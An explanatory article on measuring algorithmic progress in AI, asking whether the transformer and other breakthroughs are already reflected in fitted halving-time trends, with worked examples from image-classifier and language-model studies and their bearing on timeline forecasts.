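# Whether transformers and other past breakthroughs are already counted in measured trends of algorithmic progress

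## How algorithmic progress is measured, and what it means to count a breakthrough

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better network designs and training methods and, as researchers usually measure it, from better data too. Most studies report it as one smooth rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for language models halved about every eight months. Progress was uneven over the period studied, which includes the introduction in 2017 of the transformer, the network design that almost every large language model now uses.

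Since 2024, developers have also released reasoning models, language models that learn, mostly by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward), to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists the switch to transformers and the first reasoning models together as examples of progress in software. If the old trend already contains one advance of that size, reasoning models may need no special treatment. Or averaging across a breakthrough may hide the break in the trend that a forecaster ought to worry about. The answer depends largely on what "already contains" means, which requires a few definitions.

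### From training compute to a halving time

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A rule of thumb for language models is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

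In most of this work, performance means loss, and a lower loss is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. Some papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so the same model has a perplexity of 20.

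Loss falls with training compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula that someone has fitted to that fall. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a family of small transformers and obtained, in effect,

L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093).

The 1.9 is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and which no model can remove. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the formula gives a loss of about 4.7, and at 10¹⁷ about 4.2. The exponent, 0.093, determines how steep the curve is. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the loss above 1.9. Other versions of the law use the same idea but have separate terms for parameters and data.

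If an old method needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and a new one needs 10²⁰, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 8. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) introduced this measure for techniques that developers apply after the main training. It compares a larger model without the enhancement to a smaller model with it, and derives the gain from the ratio of their training compute. If the smaller model performs better, this ratio is only a lower bound on the gain. Because the measure was designed for techniques applied after the main training, it is natural to use it for reasoning training as well as for the transformer, although the two may differ in other respects.

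Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. For example, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run that uses methods four times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020 terms.

The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed performance to fall by half. If that compute falls by a factor G over t months, the halving time is t divided by log₂ G. A halving time of eight months corresponds to an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, and one of 7.6 months corresponds to 3x a year.

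There are two common ways to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress from historical data. The simpler one, which Epoch AI nicknames "lines on a graph", is to pick a performance level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and calculate how quickly the required compute fell. With few models, the estimate can be badly wrong because it can treat a difference between companies as progress over time. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone implies that the compute required falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, per year.

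The other way is to include time in the scaling law. Ho and colleagues multiply each model's parameter count and training data by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, then estimate the growth rates by fitting all the models at once. This gives steadier estimates, but the main formula assumes a constant rate of progress, so the result will be a constant rate even if progress came in jumps.

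### Why forecasters want the number

Some well-known forecasts depend heavily on the halving time, because its effect compounds. *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), usually known as "biological anchors", asked when a developer could afford the training compute for an AI system as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. It used the human brain, the genome and evolution to guess how much compute such a system would need with 2020 algorithms, and compared that requirement with the compute a developer could afford in each later year. Algorithmic progress lowers the requirement over time. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) gives Cotra's halving time as 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report adds that Cotra also capped the total reduction. Without the cap, a three-year halving time cuts the requirement tenfold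 in a decade, a 16-month one about 180-fold, and an eight-month one about 33,000-fold.

Cotra started from a 16-month halving time, which comes from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Cotra lengthened the halving time because she expected researchers to make faster progress on a narrow benchmark they can optimise directly than on a general system nobody has yet built. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of how the report had fared, compares an assumed gain of about 1.3x a year with an estimated 3x, and treats this gap as the main reason the report's median date of around 2050 now looks too late. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), later forecasting models, including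 Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, set their compute requirement by the same method.

### Three senses of "already counted"

The claim that the trend already counts the transformer could mean that the dataset includes models that use the transformer. This is true of the language data, as anyone can check in the list of models, but it isn't enough to infer anything about the future.

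The claim could also mean that the average includes the transformer's gain. The fit spreads this large gain over all the years in the sample, so the fitted rate is faster than it would have been without the transformer. This is also a claim about the past, but it is harder to establish because it requires an estimate of how large the gain was.

A forecaster who extrapolates the average rate of algorithmic progress assumes, even if only implicitly, that new advances will keep adding as much per year as the transformer and other past advances did. This is an assumption about how often breakthroughs arrive, and the dataset supports it only to the extent that it contains enough breakthroughs to estimate their frequency.

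Cotra saw part of the problem. As Astral Codex Ten quotes the report, it separates "relatively incremental and steady progress" from the chance of a breakthrough that turns an impossible training run into a feasible one, and it uses the 16-month figure for the incremental part. The separation is hard to keep up in practice, because a measured halving time is an average over everything that happened between two dates, large steps included. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection went further: some change of method would make the whole calculation beside the point.)

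### A worked example with one jump

If steady improvements double a field's efficiency every year for nine years, they produce a gain of 2⁹, or 512x. A single breakthrough that adds a further 8x during that period raises the total to 4,096x, or 2¹². That is twelve doublings in 108 months, so the average doubling time is nine months, even though the steady improvements alone have a doubling time of twelve months.

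Extrapolating the nine-month average doubling time over five years predicts a gain of about 102x, but this field will gain either 32x without a breakthrough or 256x with one. The forecast is therefore either about three times too high or two and a half times too low. Without a breakthrough, the field reaches 102x about 20 months later than predicted.

If breakthroughs arrive at random, at a long-run rate of one every nine years, then the average of 102x is the right typical value, on a logarithmic scale, over many five-year periods. But a five-year forecast covers only one such period, which has about a 57% chance of containing no breakthrough, a 32% chance of containing one, and an 11% chance of containing more. The long-run rate is also a guess. At the 95% level, one breakthrough in nine years is compatible with rates from one every year and a half to one every several centuries.

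The opposite mistake is to count breakthroughs twice, and the "already counted" argument is a strong objection to it. Suppose a new 8x breakthrough arrives. A forecaster who keeps the nine-month average and multiplies the result by 8 gets more than 800x over five years, but that average already includes gains from breakthroughs. A forecast can either leave the jumps in the average or count them separately on top of the twelve-month steady rate, but not both.

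### Level shifts, slope changes and the two-segment fit

A structural break is a date at which a trend stops following its old line. In a level shift, the line moves up once and then continues at its old rate, while in a slope change, the rate changes. The 8x jump is a level shift. The type of break matters more for forecasting than its size. After the level shift in the example, the right five-year forecast is still 32x, starting from a higher base. If the breakthrough had instead shortened the halving time from twelve months to six, the forecast would be 1,024x. A forecaster with data from only the year of the jump would see efficiency rise 16x in twelve months, and could extrapolate that to a million-fold gain in five years.

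A break can be hard to spot. Suppose the jump comes between year 4 and year 5, and the cumulative number of halvings is recorded once a year from year 0 to year 9, giving 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. An ordinary least-squares line through these points rises by 1.45 halvings a year, for a halving time of a little over eight months. This is even shorter than the nine-month average, because a jump in the middle of the series makes the line steeper. Yet the line accounts for 97% of the variation in the points, so the break is easy to miss from that figure alone. It is visible in the errors (each point's value minus the line's), which drift downward over the first five points, leap up at the jump and drift downward again.

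A two-segment fit draws one line through the data before a break date and another through the data after it. Here both lines rise by one halving a year, with a gap of three halvings between them, so the fit correctly shows a level shift. If there were no gap and the slopes differed, it would show a pure slope change. Real data can show some of both.

The two-segment fit always follows the points at least as closely as a single line because it has more parameters, so a closer fit is not by itself evidence of a break. Analysts deal with this by penalising the extra parameters or by testing predictions on data not used in the fit. Ho and colleagues chose among about 90 versions of their model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the model to all but one data point, checks how well it predicts the missing point, and repeats this for every point. They also tried something close to each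 type of break. One variant multiplies the loss by a constant for transformers, which works much like a level shift but depends on architecture rather than date. Another lets the rate of progress differ before and after a cutoff year.

Noise makes breaks harder to detect. If the ten yearly points in the example each had a typical error of a factor of two, a standard test would detect the 8x jump only about half the time, even if the analyst already knew when it happened. An analyst who had to search for the date would detect it less often, because some of the many candidate dates would look like breaks by chance. So interpreting a study that finds no break requires knowing how large a break it could have detected.

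A breakthrough's gain can also depend on the amount of training compute, whereas the example assumed a constant 8x. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If the new method has a larger scaling exponent, f grows with C. Their fitted curve for the LSTM, the older type of language network that the transformer displaced, has an exponent of 0.067 against the transformer's 0.093, and the two curves imply a gain of roughly 7x at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 14x at 10¹⁷. Although such an invention happens only once, its measured gain over the old method rises every year if developers keep increasing their training compute. On a plot against time, it looks like a change of slope that lasts only as long as the compute keeps growing.

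## Image classifiers from 2012 to 2022 and the breakthrough used as the starting point

The 16-month halving time that Cotra started from is based on one level of accuracy on one test, ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a program has to sort into a thousand categories. That level is the accuracy of AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, worked out how much compute later networks needed to match it.

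### Retraining published networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown took open-source versions of well-known image classifiers, trained most of them from scratch with standard settings, and noted when each one reached AlexNet's score. They set that score at 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right label is among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of images. Training compute depends on the number of operations per image, images in the training set, and passes through that set (epochs).

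AlexNet needed 90 epochs and about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed four epochs and about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, according to its developers' figures. The 16-month halving time comes from this 44-fold fall, although a fall of that size over seven years gives a little over 15 months. Hardware improving at the original rate of Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) still quotes both the 44-fold fall and the 16 months.

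Progress was much more uneven than the average suggests. Only five networks after AlexNet held the record for the lowest compute. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public table that accompanied the study, lists their dates and total gains, and the other columns below are calculated from these.

| Record-holder | Date | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over previous record | Months since previous record | Implied halving time |
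|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1x | – | – | – |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3x | 4.3x | 27 | 13 months |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11x | 2.6x | 31 | 23 months |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 21x | 1.9x | 2.5 | 3 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 25x | 1.2x | 12 | 47 months |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 44x | 1.8x | 11 | 13 months |

The halving time between consecutive records ranges from about three months to nearly four years. GoogLeNet accounts for almost two-fifths of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. After it, nobody set a record for 31 months, and then two were set within 11 weeks. Six points are too few to distinguish a steady rate from a handful of jumps.

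Residual networks, one of the best-known advances of the decade, came out during the 31-month gap. They add shortcut connections, also called residual connections, that make very deep networks trainable. ResNet-50, a standard version, never set a record because it needed about twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to reach AlexNet's score, though less than half as much as AlexNet. Two other networks in the study, VGG-11 and a Wide ResNet, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach that score. Their designers wanted higher final accuracy, but the study's low threshold means that accuracy beyond AlexNet's isn't counted. Residual connections entered the series later as components of ShuffleNet and EfficientNet, so part of the gain from a 2015 idea appears under 2017 and 2019.

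Hernandez and Brown roughly divide the 44x into at least 4.3x from sparsity (connecting only some of a network's units to each other), 1.8x from automated search for better designs, and about 5.8x from residual connections and batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale. These figures are informed guesses, because they ran few experiments that removed one component at a time.

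The sizes of the individual steps are also uncertain because they depend on how each network was trained. Hernandez and Brown changed how the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, declined over time, and this often raised a network's measured efficiency by two to four times, as much as most of the steps in the table. The overall rate is less sensitive to training choices. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 epochs, when the network had almost reached its final accuracy, the total gain would have been 30x instead of 44x, but the halving time would have risen only to about 17 months.

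### The transformer against older translation models

Every record-holder in the ImageNet series is a convolutional network, a design that slides small filters across an image. Because the series contains no transformers, even the weakest form of the "already counted" argument fails for the 16-month rate.

In a side result of the same study, Hernandez and Brown compared the smaller of the two original transformers, from 2017, with Seq2Seq, a 2014 system, on English-to-French translation. Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The transformer matched it after some 6.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 20% of its full training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸. This 61-fold reduction over three years is equivalent to halving the required compute every six months, far faster than on ImageNet.

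The 61x figure includes more than the gain from the transformer design. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) reports that Seq2Seq scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, by combining five LSTMs. The best single LSTM scored 30.6. OpenAI lists the compute for the whole ensemble, so some of the 61x comes from training one network instead of five. The figure also includes other advances made between 2014 and 2017. Hernandez and Brown put the gain over GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system, at 9x, which is probably closer to the transformer's own contribution. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, reports a better score than the previous best single model with less than a quarter of the training compute. These figures are compatible because they use different baselines and target scores, but a forecaster would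 get very different rates of progress from them.

### The advance that AlexNet itself made

The winners of the first two ImageNet competitions extracted hand-designed features from each photograph and fed them to a standard statistical classifier. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), they got 28.2% of images wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, where an image counted as wrong if the right label was not among five guesses. AlexNet cut the error to 16.4% in 2012, while the runner-up, which still used the older approach, got 26.2% wrong. By 2013 the vast majority of entrants had switched to deep convolutional networks.

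AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump equaled three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on whether one extrapolates the error rate, its logarithm or its reciprocal. The earlier rate is a line through the results of only two competitions, so even the six-year figure is not very reliable.

The 44x figure excludes this jump because the series starts with AlexNet, whose gain is defined as 1. Hernandez and Brown believed that AlexNet had greatly reduced the compute needed to reach its level of accuracy, but they saw no tractable way to measure the reduction. For new capabilities in general, they suggested that the gain might be 100x or more.

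Suppose, for illustration, that AlexNet was 100 times as efficient as a scaled-up version of the 2011 winner would have been. A series that began in 2011 would then show a gain of 4,400x in about eight years, and a halving time of eight months instead of 16. Starting the series one year earlier would double the measured pace of progress, even though progress after 2012 would be the same.

This bias is hard to avoid. Researchers tend to track a benchmark once a breakthrough has made it interesting, and AlexNet is the reason that so many of them cared about ImageNet. A series that starts at the moment of greatest interest will therefore often start just after a jump. (In language models, too, the measured rate depends on the choice of baseline algorithm, as Gundlach and colleagues point out.)

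### Abilities that no earlier model had

A fixed threshold also registers a way to reach 79.1% with less compute, but not the gain when a network first reaches 95%. That gain could be measured by how much compute AlexNet would have needed to reach 95%, but the amount might be absurdly large, and if AlexNet's accuracy levels off below 95%, no amount would be enough.

Hernandez and Brown use the board game Go as an example. DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to reach AlphaGo's level. Nobody would run that experiment, so the gain never appears in data on observed savings. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the announcement of the study, describes a two-stage pattern in which developers first obtain a new ability using a great deal of compute and then learn to reproduce it with much less. An algorithmic breakthrough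 in the first stage may reduce the compute needed from a "totally infeasible" amount to a large but feasible one. The 44x figure measures only the second stage, so Hernandez and Brown thought it might strongly underestimate progress in image classification.

They also checked a harder threshold, ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%, and found a halving time of 17 months, close to the main series' 16 months. But that series starts with ResNet-50, so it leaves out ResNet-50's own advance, just as the main series leaves out AlexNet's.

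*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the estimated time for the required compute to halve depends heavily on the threshold chosen for top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first guess. The halving time was 7.7 months at a threshold of 60%, 6.7 months at 80% and 5.4 months at 84%. At 88% it was 0.67 months, which would mean that the compute required falls by a factor of about 250,000 a year. That rate is not a sound basis for extrapolation, because early networks would have needed almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so the comparison at that level credits nearly everything to algorithms.

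### A nine-month estimate from a statistical model

To avoid depending on a single threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one formula to more than a hundred published image classifiers. They retrained nothing, and took accuracy, compute and data from the original papers or estimated them. Leaving out a noise term, their model is

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute).

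P is top-1 accuracy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. D has the same form as C, but with the number of training images in place of compute. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a model needs both enough compute and enough data to be accurate. Compute is measured relative to AlexNet's, and time is measured from 2012, so AlexNet's own advance is not counted here either.

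The halving time follows from the two coefficients in C. A year of progress adds 0.159 to C, and halving the compute subtracts 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, so progress makes up for a halving in 0.107/0.159 of a year, or about eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the model to many random resamples of the data, which gave a mean of 8.95 months and a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. Over five years, the slow end of this interval implies a gain of about 5x and the fast end a gain of more than 100,000x. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

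In *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu then divided the gains in accuracy between algorithms, compute and data. The credit each receives depends on the order in which one adds them, since extra compute helps more when data is plentiful. They therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the credit over every possible order. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, algorithms got 65% of the credit and compute 35%. From AlexNet to ViT-e, a large vision transformer, algorithms got 42%, compute 44% and data 15%. Their summary rounds the overall split to 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data.

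In this split, "algorithms" means the passage of time. The formula has no term for a network's design, so it predicts the same accuracy for a convolutional network and a vision transformer with the same year, compute and data. The 42% therefore does not measure what the transformer contributed. Erdil and Besiroglu used a single compute exponent for all designs, although they discussed whether some methods might help only at scale. They left out networks that came from automated design search, because these probably scale differently. That exclusion applies to EfficientNet, the last record-holder in the older series.

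They also did not test for a break. They assumed a constant rate because they had so few models, most of them recent, that a separate estimate for each year would have been too noisy. They warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant. In the online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of its two authors agreed with Cotra that progress towards general AI would be slower than progress on a narrow benchmark, and advised against using a rate of about one doubling a year to forecast it.

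Pooling the designs may have done little harm here, because the transformer's advantage in vision seems to be small. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, found that it needed two to four times less compute than ResNets for the same performance, but ResNets were five years old by then. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained a newer convolutional design, NFNet, on about four billion images. Their largest model reached 90.3% on ImageNet after 110,000 hours of processor time, against 90.2% for a vision transformer that would have taken an estimated 120,000 hours on the same chips. NFNets suit those chips particularly well, and the transformer would have been somewhat ahead on the previous generation. Either way, the gap is far smaller than the 9x gap in translation, so even a well-designed test for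 a break at the vision transformer might have found nothing. Text is a better place to look for a break, and Ho and colleagues later applied the same kind of model to it.

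## Language models from 2012 to 2023 and the transformer's place in the fitted trend

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models on three standard test sets: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older corpus. Most results came from about 200 papers, and the team tested another 25 models itself. Only about 231 models had a known perplexity, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data, all of which the analysis requires. The analysis covers only pre-training and excludes techniques that developers apply to a finished model.

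The cleaned dataset had 103 transformers and 127 models of other kinds, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM. It is an open question how much the eight-month halving time depends on the transformers.

### From publication dates to a halving time

Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which has separate terms for parameters and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too little data. The main version of their model drops E, because the data are too noisy to estimate it precisely, and lets A and B differ between test sets.

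They then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the publication date Y, counted in years from a reference date Y₀:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

The formula treats a model from a later year as if it had more parameters and data than it has. The date stands in for everything that makes newer models more efficient, including better training data, which the formula can't separate from better algorithms.

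Training compute is about 6ND, so if effective parameters grow at rate a and effective data at rate b, effective compute grows at rate a + b and the halving time is ln 2/(a + b). Each rate is the yearly rate of decline in the corresponding term of the loss, divided by that term's exponent for parameters or data. For data, the fitted values are 0.036 per year and 0.040, so b is 0.90 and effective data doubles about every nine months. For parameters, they are 0.004 and 0.068, so a is only 0.06. The resulting halving time is 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months is the median of 100 refits to random resamples of the data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

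The estimated split of progress between parameters and data is unreliable. Neither yearly coefficient is distinguishable from zero, and when one is high in a resample, the other is low. The combined rate is steadier, so Ho and colleagues report only that rate.

The model predicts held-out results well, with an R² of about 0.91, but this is weak evidence that progress was smooth. The formula assumes a constant rate, so unless someone adds a term for a break, a jump caused by the transformer would be absorbed into the average rate, the exponents or the errors.

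Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, as Erdil and Besiroglu had done for images, to divide the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 transformer. They attributed about 79% of it to the larger number of parameters and 21% to greater efficiency. But their formula, like the one for images, doesn't account for architecture, so the 21% is the share that two years of average progress would have contributed.

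### The 22,000-fold gain

The study's most quoted number is that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute. Ho and colleagues got this number by extrapolating a halving time over nine years, which they called naive. It implies a halving time of about 7.5 months, because they used an estimate pooled from several versions of the model. Their main estimate of 8.4 months would give about 7,400 times. A difference of less than a month in the halving time therefore changes the total threefold, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

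Ho and colleagues also pointed out that their data show no gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x. This is partly because nobody trained very large models with the methods of 2014, so the newer models have no older equivalents to be compared with. Some innovations may also help only at large scale, in which case a small model with every modern improvement would fall well short of a 22,000-fold gain. They said that their work offers no compelling evidence that such small models could match much larger ones.

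Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless took 22,000x as the total they had to explain with their experiments, and dated it from 2012 instead of 2014. This number is an extrapolation, which matters because anyone estimating the transformer's share of past progress is likely to divide by it.

### Looking for a change of rate in 2017

Ho and colleagues tested for a change of rate by letting the halving time differ before and after the start of a chosen year, using several cutoffs between 2016 and 2020. The median halving time was shorter after every cutoff, usually only slightly, but the difference was very pronounced for 2017. They found no strong evidence of a "drastic speedup", but noted that the test had too little statistical power to rule out smaller changes.

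The 2017 result arguably deserves more weight than that, because the transformer paper came out in June of that year. When an analyst tries several dates and one stands out, chance is a natural explanation. But an analyst allowed only one cutoff to test for the transformer's effect would probably have chosen 2017, and the unremarkable results at other dates would then be no reason to discount this one.

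The data from before the cutoff are the problem. Ho and colleagues describe them as relatively sparse before 2017. The two WikiText test sets date only from 2016, so most results for older models presumably come from Penn Treebank alone. A halving time estimated from a few models on one small benchmark can easily be extreme.

The timing of the acceleration also fits the transformer less well than it first appears. The earliest decoder-only transformer in the dataset, the type behind the GPT models, dates from 2018, so most of the 2017 models are probably recurrent networks. Moving the cutoff from the start of 2017 to the start of 2018 shifts these models from "after" to "before" and leaves nearly all the transformers in "after". If transformers had caused the acceleration, it should show up at least as clearly with the later cutoff, and it doesn't. The 2017 result could reflect better recurrent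 networks, sparse early data or both.

Measurement also changed around the same time. Older models usually predicted whole words, while GPT and its successors predicted pieces of words. According to Ho and colleagues, this switch can cut perplexity by about 30% in an otherwise unchanged LSTM, and they expected it to exaggerate progress from GPT onwards. Since they estimate that a year of algorithmic progress cuts perplexity by about 10%, a 30% cut would look like more than three years of progress. When they added a term for vocabulary size, the halving time for the overall trend hardly changed, at 8.0 months. But a one-time change could affect a test around a single date much more than an average over a decade.

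Even with better data, a test for a change of rate would be a poor way to detect a pure level shift.

Three transformers from 2019 or later give some idea, more directly, of the rate of progress after the transformer was introduced. Ho and colleagues measured how quickly the compute needed to match each one's performance fell. The halving times were 5.9 months for GPT-2's level, 6.9 months for Gopher's and 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's. The first transformers predate all three, so the switch from LSTMs contributes nothing to these rates, which still fall on both sides of the long-run average of 8.4 months. This is only mild evidence that fast progress did not depend on the switch alone, because each trend line is based on a handful of models. In the later version of the study, with a partly different selection, the halving times were 11.7 and 16.6 months, both longer than the long-run average.

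### A separate term for the transformer

To estimate the transformer's own contribution, Ho and colleagues used the version of their model that multiplies a transformer's predicted loss by a constant. The fitted constant lowers that loss by 4.6%, with a 95% interval of 3.0% to 7.0%.

In this fit, loss falls by only about 5% for each tenfold increase in compute, so an older design would need several times the compute to match the transformer's 4.6% reduction. Ho and colleagues calculated how far they could shrink a transformer's parameters and data before its predicted loss rose to that of the older design. They found a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2x, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x, for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about the frontier at the time. At 10²² FLOP the estimate was 6.6x.

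To express the gain in months of trend, multiply the number of doublings it contains by the halving time:

log₂(7.2) × 8.4 months ≈ 24 months.

The ends of the interval convert to about 14 and 46 months if the halving time is exactly 8.4 months. If the gain is instead exactly 7.2x, the uncertainty in the halving time gives a range of 13 to 41 months. Ho and colleagues reached a similar figure, nearly two years, by noting that 7.2x is about 20% of 22,000x on a logarithmic scale and taking 20% of nine years.

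On this estimate, the transformer was a large advance but accounts for only 2.8 of the 12.9 halvings that occur in nine years at 8.4 months each. Subtracting it leaves about ten halvings from the rest of the field, or one every 10.8 months. Across the interval for the transformer's gain, that figure ranges from roughly 10 to 15 months. Over five years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of 141x and one of 10.8 months gives 47x, so a forecast that wrongly assumes another advance as large as the transformer would be about three times too high.

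The fit does not support the subtraction that gives 10.8 months as the rate without the transformer. When the transformer has its own term, the other coefficients change as well, and their published values imply that the remaining progress halved compute needs every 5.7 months. The rest of the field therefore looks faster, when one would expect it to look slower. The main reason is that the data exponent falls from 0.040 to 0.029, which makes any given reduction in loss equivalent to more compute. The coefficients are much too uncertain for 5.7 months to be a serious estimate, and Ho and colleagues don't offer it as one.

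Ho and colleagues removed the transformers and fitted the trend to the remaining models. The estimated halving time was 8.8 months, close to the 8.4 months estimated with transformers included, but its 95% interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means that the compute required grows over time, so the remaining models can't establish that there was any progress. The similarity of the two estimates therefore doesn't show whether the transformer affected the trend.

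In Epoch AI's summary of the study, the researchers caution that the model cannot reliably estimate the effect of specific innovations. That caution applies to the estimate they report alongside it, that the transformer was equivalent to two years of algorithmic progress.

### Fits in which the slope changes

With a constant multiplier, the transformer is assumed to help small and large models about equally. If it instead made loss fall more steeply with scale, the exponents should change. Ho and colleagues tried several versions of this idea and compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The table gives each version's lowest average squared error.

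| How the fit represents progress | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Effective parameters and data grow with the date (main model) | 0.0486 |
| The same, and exponents also change with the date | 0.0486 |
| The same as the main model, but transformers have their own exponents | 0.0501 |
| Only the exponents change with the date | 0.0630 |
| Transformers have their own exponents, and the date has no effect | 0.0641 |
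| No progress at all | 0.0631 |

The main model, with a constant rate of progress, predicts as well as a combined model that also lets the exponents change, so the data give no reason to prefer a purely constant rate. Ho and colleagues kept the simpler model partly because most of the progress in the combined model still came from the constant rate. A model with only changing exponents predicted no better than one without any progress.

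The fifth row is relevant to a stronger claim about the transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, argues that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of the method. Because the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows with training compute, larger training runs alone can look like better algorithms. If the gain were ten times larger at 2025 training scales than at 2018 scales, Ho and colleagues' method would record an extra tenfold improvement over those years without any new algorithm.

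The mechanism is plausible, because a fit with a single slope has no other way to account for a steeper one. But a tenfold gain over seven years amounts to a halving time of about 25 months, so an artifact of this size could explain only part of a trend with an eight-month halving time. The essay offers the tenfold figure as an illustration, and the real effect could be larger. The fifth row is close to the extreme version of the claim, in which the transformer's steeper slope is the only progress. It predicts new results no better than assuming no progress.

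This version of the test isn't decisive either, because it forces transformers and older designs to perform equally at the smallest scale in the dataset and relies on noisy results collected from different papers. Training the two designs side by side can test the slopes far more directly.

### The conference version and a misquoted 60x

The study first appeared in March 2024. In the paper's version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held that December, Ho and colleagues still report a halving time of about eight months. The interval has widened from 5–14 months to 2–22, even though the confidence level has dropped from 95% to 90%. The new interval covers a range of fitted models instead of only the preferred one. The preferred model now gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3, and the pooled median is 7.5 months.

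The wider interval makes the transformer's share of the trend much less certain. At 22 months per halving, nine years of progress come to only about 30x, and a 7.2x gain from the transformer would be more than half of that on a logarithmic scale. At two months per halving, the same gain would be a very small share of the total.

The estimate of the transformer's gain rose to 9.6x, which Ho and colleagues still equate with nearly two years of progress. Its interval, 4.3x to 34.5x, is narrower than before, partly because the confidence level is lower. The interval also reflects only the preferred version of the model. When they added the transformer term to other versions, most gave similar results, but three gave a notably larger gain.

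Neither version contains the 60x gain for the switch from LSTMs to transformers that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the study. They describe their own extrapolated estimate of 77x, for 2017 compute levels, as slightly larger than earlier ones. The 60x figure probably comes from a sentence in which Ho and colleagues mention Hernandez and Brown's 61x for translation, which includes more than the transformer's own gain. Ho and colleagues' own estimates are 7.2x and 9.6x, and 60x is above the upper end of both intervals. The 77x estimate is therefore eight to eleven times the study's, so the two methods disagree far more than Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

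### Selection bias in the fitted rate

The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe, and that differences in algorithm quality can bias the estimated rate of progress if they are related to how much data or compute each developer uses.

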